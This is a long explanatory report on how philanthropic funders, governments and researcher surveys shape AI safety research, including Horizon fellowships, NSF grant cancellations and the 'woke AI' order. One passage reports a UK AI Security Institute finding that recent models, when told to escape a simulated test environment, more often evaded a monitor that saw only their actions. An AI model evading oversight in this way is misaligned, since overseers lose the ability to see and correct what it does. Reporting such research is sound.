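The donors, employers and researchers often know each other well. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has hired people from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in effective altruism. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Such ties are common in small fields, and Transformer's sources say that people generally handle them in good faith. But a researcher who offends people in this group could lose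 a funder, an employer and several friends at once.

### Horizon's fellows in Washington

Congress has few staff who understand AI, so non-profits lend it some. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows them to pay the salaries of people who work in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy placed 15 fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. It set aside nearly $3 million for them, or about $200,000 each. The programme then became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which arranges placements of one or two years, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

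In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

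Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias and privacy, and that licences would protect the biggest companies from competition.

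Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the funders. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

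The evidence on whether fellows were screened for their beliefs is ambiguous. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that described the fellowship as open to people who shared the funder's concern with global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship in AI and biosecurity policy will attract people who already worry about those subjects.

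Politico's investigation is good evidence that the fellows had access, but much weaker evidence of what they changed. Senator Todd Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", so one of the supposed beneficiaries wasn't asking for the policy. Blumenthal's licensing plan had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. A better test would compare how offices' bills and hearings changed after a fellow arrived with the changes at similar offices that had none. Even this could mislead, because offices about to work on AI have more reason to want a fellow.

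The complaint about secrecy is better supported. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final and that funders have no influence on its conclusions. Even if that's true, congressional staff can't take a funder's views into account if they don't know who the funder is.

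Horizon's influence may also last long after a placement ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends donating to Horizon, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Complaints have also come from the right. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objects that fellows have worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, many of whom support restricting chip exports to China. Horizon has since run an event with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, in August 2026, as advertised in Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

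### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make a much broader claim about the ideology behind this money. They group seven sets of ideas under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better. The other two sets of ideas are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

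Gebru and Torres made the full argument in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It starts with Francis Galton and other early eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies are closely connected to it. In the 1990s genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this a second wave of eugenics. They argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive in the community's preoccupation with IQ and in statements by its leading figures.

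According to Gebru and Torres, the movement's followers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, to bring paradise if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. Billionaires who share this vision have contributed tens of billions of dollars, which Gebru and Torres say has motivated much of the work on AGI. They consider that work inherently unsafe because engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They also argue that talk of extinction lets the companies building such systems present themselves as safety organisations.

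The historical part of this argument is weak. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that it assumes a movement inherits the faults of every earlier movement it descends from. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, so a researcher who uses regression to find racial bias in hiring software relies on his work more directly than most effective altruists do, and nobody thinks that discredits her results. The history would matter if the AI safety community still held eugenic views. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which many people in the field have read, discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. That is some evidence that the community does hold such views, but only a survey could show how common they are.

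The other main objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon get very strange. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections. Brennan's complaint is that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. (Brennan is not a neutral party either, as the article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism.)

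This objection is strongest against TESCREAL as an explanation of funding. Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires includes Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund research on AI's dangers, and Andreessen, who spends money to defeat candidates who want regulation. If the same ideology leads donors to fund opposite sides, it can't explain which research they fund.

Torres has replied that transhumanism is so common in Silicon Valley that many people there don't bother to use the word. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this* includes this defence and a critic's answer that Torres gives no sources for the most serious accusations. The defence makes the claim harder to refute, because it explains away any denial of being a transhumanist.

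Some of the argument doesn't depend on Galton. People who feared AI helped finance two of the companies now building it. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and Tallinn led the 2021 investment round in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. Levine says the OpenAI grant was for safety work, but it went to a company that was trying to build AGI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on the same genealogy but also makes an independent complaint, that companies write their own rules for dangerous models and so decide which catastrophes count without any democratic process.

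### The field's "epistemic culture"

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make a more modest claim, about how the AI safety community works rather than where its ideas came from. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and ask how its members build and maintain it. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, which relies on close observation of a group instead of measurement.

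In the podcast interview *Episode 101* of Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed says that her team's research began with the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, financed for less than a year in 2022. She found that recruits tended to come from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, and had helped create a pool of about $20 million in grants at the US National Science Foundation.

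Ahmed is critical of the field and says many researchers consider its work pseudoscientific. But when asked whether the community is distorting institutions such as think tanks, she says no, because it uses them as their designers intended.

The study describes well how money and ideas spread together, but it is much weaker evidence that this community is unusually closed. A team that starts its search from one donor's grants will find people connected by that donor's money, and Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Specialists in most subjects have also read the same books and know the same people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more disagreement about the main questions than an outsider might expect.

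People within the field also worry about conformity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. If he is right, the donors were influencing which methods researchers used to reduce a danger that everyone involved already took seriously. Hendrycks's own centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so its grants evidently don't guarantee agreement.

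### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint from inside the movement concerns a December 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. They said a small group with unusual values should not decide for everyone which risks to take, and called for more democratic methods.

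In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to the paper. The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She wrote that the two had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Some reviewers accused them of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Others said the movement was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that anyone who criticised central figures might be unable to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

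Cremer said she didn't know whether this fear was justified, and she didn't accuse any funder of trying to block the paper. She also said that many effective altruists had engaged with the arguments carefully and respectfully. Her account is evidence that colleagues tried to have the paper withheld because of what they guessed donors wanted. Donors can have this effect without doing anything if there are so few of them that people worry about upsetting one. But the account comes from one side, and without the reviewers' comments an outsider can't tell how many objections were about money and how many were about weaknesses in the paper.

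William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied under the post that he was sorry people had discouraged them. He offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas or help find money for it. Other readers praised his response, but an offer from a powerful donor's ally doesn't make anyone less dependent on donors, and that dependence was a large part of Cremer's complaint. She had asked for structural changes, such as breaking up large funders and protecting whistleblowers.

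The movement has since paid for a lot of criticism. In 2022 it offered $100,000 in prizes for critiques of effective altruism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, awarded $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. The two top prizes, of $50,000 each, went to sceptical essays. One argued that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its makers' control. That contest was about AI, though, not the power of donors. Transformer's article on insularity comes closer to that subject, and Coefficient pays for most of Transformer's work.

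### Whether the money selects for belief

Some people worried about AI risk long before there was much funding for research on it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and few others worked on the problem for almost a decade. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed after a career at universities and Google. Donations can't explain why such people worry, but they could explain why the field grew so fast and why newcomers tend to agree with its founders.

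Suppose a survey found that researchers with grants from these donors put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, while similar researchers without grants put it at 5%. The donors might have preferred worried applicants, or perhaps only worried people applied. The researchers might also have become more worried after they got the money, because their colleagues were worried or because they wanted another grant. The survey alone would not be enough to tell which of these happened.

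Records of rejected applications would help show whether donors favoured applicants who believed in AI risk. The donors did so if their reviewers rejected sceptics more often than believers with equally good proposals. If hardly any sceptics applied, the donors had few to fund, although their reputation might have discouraged sceptics from applying.

To test whether grants change recipients' views on AI risk, a researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar when they apply. If both began with an average risk estimate of 15%, and two years later the winners' average had risen to 25% while the other group's had not changed, the grant or the work it paid for would be the likely cause. The survey would have to include unsuccessful applicants who had left the field, since they may be the ones who stopped worrying.

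Tallinn's fund set up something close to an experiment in 2024, when it added two panels of three recommenders each, Fairness and Freedom, to its main panel of six, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). All three panels could consider the same eligible applications, and the fund publishes what each panel recommended. If the panels favour very different organisations, the choice of recommenders matters a great deal. If they mostly agree, the pool of applicants probably matters more, though Tallinn's published priorities may influence both who applies and what the panels choose.

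## Government pressure on AI research

Governments have more ways to influence research than donors do. They can award and cancel grants, tell partner laboratories what to work on, attach conditions to the AI they buy, and ask companies to keep dangerous findings secret. They can also create agencies, rename them, and change their tasks. Much of this is ordinary steering, which an elected government is entitled to do with public money. Its effect on research is hard to measure because agencies and researchers both change their wording. For example, an agency can remove "safety" from its name and keep testing the same models for the same dangers, and a researcher can remove "equity" from a proposal and carry on with the same study.

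### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to research and test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements the first of their kind.

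The institute lost favour when Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Axios (2025) reported that the administration had left the institute's staff out of its delegation and that they also faced job cuts.

In March NIST sent a new agreement to the scientists who work with the institute. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. It asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. Ideological bias is reasonable to study, since a chatbot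 used by millions of people could have a political slant. But the new wording gives scientists a reason to test whether a chatbot leans left while removing their reason to test whether it marks down black job applicants.

Robertson reported in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that the center would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Tech Policy Press objects that the renamed center aims to capture other countries' institutes rather than collaborate with them, but concedes that the old institute also served American dominance.

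The centre's testing has since grown. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and it kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI after renegotiating them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). At the end of that month, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium. It told The National (2026) that the group had expanded its goals to include innovation and adoption, and that six task groups would work on measuring and evaluating AI. The government therefore expanded its work on dangerous capabilities while changing how it described that work. There is no similar evidence that the centre kept up research on fairness or on labelling AI-generated content.

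### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024, began cancelling grants in large batches in April 2025. By 21 May it had cancelled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, almost half of them from its science education division, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*.

NSF (2025) says it cancelled awards that did not fit its priorities, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. It says it has always set priorities within the policies of Congress and the administration. It cites free speech as its reason for cancelling the misinformation awards, and says it will not support research that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans.

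Critics object mainly to the procedure. NSF normally looks for evidence that a project has broken its terms before ending a grant, and it allows an appeal. It refused to consider appeals against these cancellations. *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that, according to staff, the driving force was the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, whose officials had arrived days earlier. One staff member said it was "as though the foundation has been hijacked".

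It is hard to say how much AI research NSF cut. *NSF Summary*, from the grant-tracking project Grant Witness, lists 85 cancelled grants in computer and information science, worth $44.6 million. They make up 8% of the 1,043 cancellations in its table, a count well below NSF's own total. Some of the 85 may have nothing to do with AI, and the figure excludes AI projects that other divisions funded.

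Most of the known examples involve work on AI's effects on people. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a project on using AI to reduce bias in medical information and others on helping people detect deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching the public about AI, and told Miller and Zimmer (2025) it was the one she had thought was "totally safe". Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania lost a similar grant on 26 April, three days after Trump signed an order promoting AI education, according to The Hechinger Report.

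Such mistakes would be likely if officials chose which grants to cancel by their wording. An Urban Institute analysis, reported in Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*, found words such as "diverse" or "underrepresented" in nearly 90% of the cancelled grants and about 50% of the others. NSF had by then cancelled 4% of its active projects. On these figures, it cancelled about 7% of the grants with such words and 0.8% of those without, which made grants with them roughly eight times as likely to be cancelled. But most grants with such words survived, so the wording alone can't explain which grants NSF cancelled.

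NSF says it has no list of forbidden words, but a list of grants compiled by Senator Ted Cruz may have mattered more. In October 2024, he named 3,483 grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". Education Week (2025) reports that slightly more than half of the cancelled grants were on his list, and that ProPublica found many of the listed grants had nothing to do with DEI.

The government protected AI research. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences" while keeping AI funding level, according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. Klein (2025) reported that NSF also cut its funding for research on science teaching in schools by about half and refocused the rest mainly on AI. These changes clearly steer research towards AI and away from studying whom it might harm or mislead.

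It is less clear whether researchers have changed what they study. The Washington Free Beacon reported in *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* that the share of NSF grants with DEI language has fallen to its lowest level since 2001. But Leif Rasmussen, whose company DeepAudit analyses grants, told the Free Beacon that applicants may be describing the same research in different words.

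*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how the NSF withdrew two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding software features that serve some users worse because of their gender, a few weeks after approving the project's latest report. The paper's broader evidence is weak. It cites a fall of about 10% in the number of papers that Google Scholar lists for 2025, but this is a search engine's estimate, and research often takes more than a year to be published.

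A court forced NSF to restore 114 awards in June 2025, in a case brought by University of California researchers. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers say they received none. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, notes that the suspended grants cover a wide range of subjects and include two that the court had restored. Ross, who tracks the cuts to help affected researchers, thinks the government is targeting the university. If so, the suspensions are political pressure, but we can't infer from them which research the government dislikes.

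### The order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits models from manipulating their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

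The order cites two examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. These are real faults, and a government has good reason not to buy a model that gets history wrong. The order also says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models that private customers buy. Trump was less measured at the signing, saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

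Critics say the order imposes an ideology while claiming to remove one. Brookings calls Trump's view the inverse of Biden's, who had warned in his own order that AI could reproduce existing inequities. The text of Trump's order supports the critics in one respect, because it names only one ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts. If an official asked a model whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would mention experiments in which identical applications got fewer replies when the name sounded black, but another official could call that answer ideological.

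The order has become milder in practice. It lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) repeated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires vendors to supply usage rules, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules.

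The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, restored the reference to DEI in a draft clause in March 2026 and removed it again in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version, which became mandatory in October, requires only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government still "reserves the right" to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says this phrase "could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

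Other agencies have kept stricter terms. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued model contract language in October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory, though they may adapt the wording. Vendors have 15 business days to answer a notice about an offending output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids a model to favour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, which is more even-handed than the president's wording. It also requires tests with paired prompts. For example, a tester might request the same speech for a Democrat and a Republican and compare the results.

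The Energy Department exempts its management and operating contracts for now because it finds the policy hard to apply to basic and applied research. Contractors run most of the national laboratories under such contracts, so some of the government's most important AI research is outside these terms. The order could still affect the AI everyone else uses, since a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Researchers could test this by putting paired questions to models released before and after the order. Even a clear shift would not prove that the order caused it, because companies also adjust their models to please ordinary users.

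### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also penalise a company for what it says. Early in 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars it from some defence work. Semafor had already reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant Anthropic when he complained about "woke AI".

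Two courts have reached different conclusions about the government's measures against Anthropic. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked most of them, and in August she ruled that they were illegal. She wrote that the Pentagon's records gave Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason, and called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

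The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand. Both could also be right about the motive, since officials may have a real security concern and also want to punish a critic. The records Lin cites are unusually direct evidence of the wish to punish. But Anthropic's offence was publicising a contract dispute, so the case is weak evidence that the government punishes companies for warning about existential risk. A cautious company might still decide to keep all its disagreements with the Pentagon private.

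### The request to pause cryptography research

Some government pressure on AI research is not ideological. In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that would coordinate with it. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government first.

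The stated reason was security, which has independent support. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though the agency saw no immediate threat. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

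Withholding a flaw until people can fix it is normal practice in computer security. Pausing research is more drastic, because it also stops researchers from finding the next flaw before an attacker does. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also has its own interest, because it intercepts foreign communications and could use a weakness that other countries don't know about.

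### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched the world's first state AI safety institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute had dropped misinformation and other risks to society, and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control.

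The institute's later work contradicts much of this. In December 2025, its researchers published a study in *Science* of language models they had trained to be persuasive about politics. The models became up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate, which is effectively a finding about misinformation. The institute has also studied how many people use chatbots for emotional support. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, when researchers told models to escape from a simulated test environment, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Loss of control therefore stayed on the institute's agenda. The only topics the government expressly dropped were bias and freedom of speech, and none of these studies is about either.

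### State direction in China

China's government directs AI research more openly. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and listed the fields researchers should pursue. It also called for work on ethics, law and safety, so state direction does not rule out research on AI's dangers.

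Political control is strictest over the output of AI products. China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. The American order also regulates models' answers, but only in models the government buys, and it doesn't forbid companies to sell other models elsewhere. A Chinese team can publish a paper on how models might deceive their users, but could hardly publish one that ranks Chinese chatbots by how accurately they describe the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

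Rivalry between the United States and China steers American research too. The Genesis Mission is a US Energy Department programme to put AI agents to work throughout science. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) calls it a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one, because its purpose is to keep the country's technological lead, particularly over China. That purpose could affect which sciences get the agents first without changing any result the agents produce.

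### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a shared account of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who produced the first edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its contents. The report does not recommend policies, which gives governments less reason to fight over the text.

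This arrangement limits what a dissatisfied government can do. According to Time, the United States withheld its support from the second edition in February 2026, but the experts published it anyway. Governments may still have influence through their choice of panel members. Bengio's leadership also invites suspicion because he is one of the best-known people warning about catastrophe. An author with an agenda could give one danger more space than the evidence warrants, even if every statement were accurate.

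The report handles disagreement among experts mainly by describing the range of their views. It says AI progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. It also presents both sides of what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless measures and those that wait may act too late. The first edition said experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Describing the range of views is fairer than presenting a compromise that nobody holds, but it doesn't tell readers whether "some" means a handful of experts or half the field.

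## Whether prominent voices represent AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about their views on AI risk. The results help show whether the people who dominate the public debate hold views similar to those of other researchers.

Many of the starkest warnings come from people who have worked at a few companies. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade made headlines, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Yann LeCun, by contrast, says he has no concerns about extinction.

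Irving is one of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed for a series. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members were overrepresented.

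### What the surveys asked

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known series of surveys since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. The researchers asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw a general version of the question, a version with a 100-year limit, or a version about only those catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI. The median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two.

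AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the general version had risen to 10% and the average was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London that includes Jack Stilgoe asked AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,718 answers, sorted into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

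Four other surveys are smaller or have a different purpose. Luye Bao and two colleagues grouped AI scientists by how they see the technology's risks and benefits. The AAAI asked its members about the direction of the field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts who doubt the existential risk from AI are less familiar with safety research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted specialists in AI risk instead of AI researchers in general.

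| Survey | Population | Date | Answers analysed | Response rate | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI venues | Oct 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% or 10% |
| AI Impacts, next round | Authors at the same venues | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Median on the general version: 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% | 3% most worried about existential risk |
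| Bao and colleagues | Authors of AI articles | Published 2025 | 2,352 | 8% | 41% see both high risks and high benefits |
| AAAI | Members of the society | Published 2025 | 475 | – | 76% doubt that scaling up current methods will produce general intelligence |
| Field | Mostly authors at one conference | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
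| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in AI risk | Sept–Nov 2025 | 272 | 20% where known | 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 |

### How one researcher can give both answers

People who think the danger of extinction is exaggerated tend to cite UCL's 3%, and people who think it is serious tend to cite AI Impacts' 5%. The two figures are compatible, because the same person could contribute to both.

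Suppose a researcher is almost certain that AI-generated fakes will damage elections in her country within five years, and also thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. If the UCL team asks for her greatest worry, she writes "deepfakes" and is among the 97% who didn't name existential risk. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she answers 5% and is among the half of respondents who gave at least that much. If every AI researcher shared her views, UCL would have found that no one was most worried about extinction, and AI Impacts would still have found a median of 5%.

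AI Impacts' own data suggest that many researchers think like this. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. If Grace and colleagues had asked only for each researcher's top worry, extinction would probably have ranked low too.

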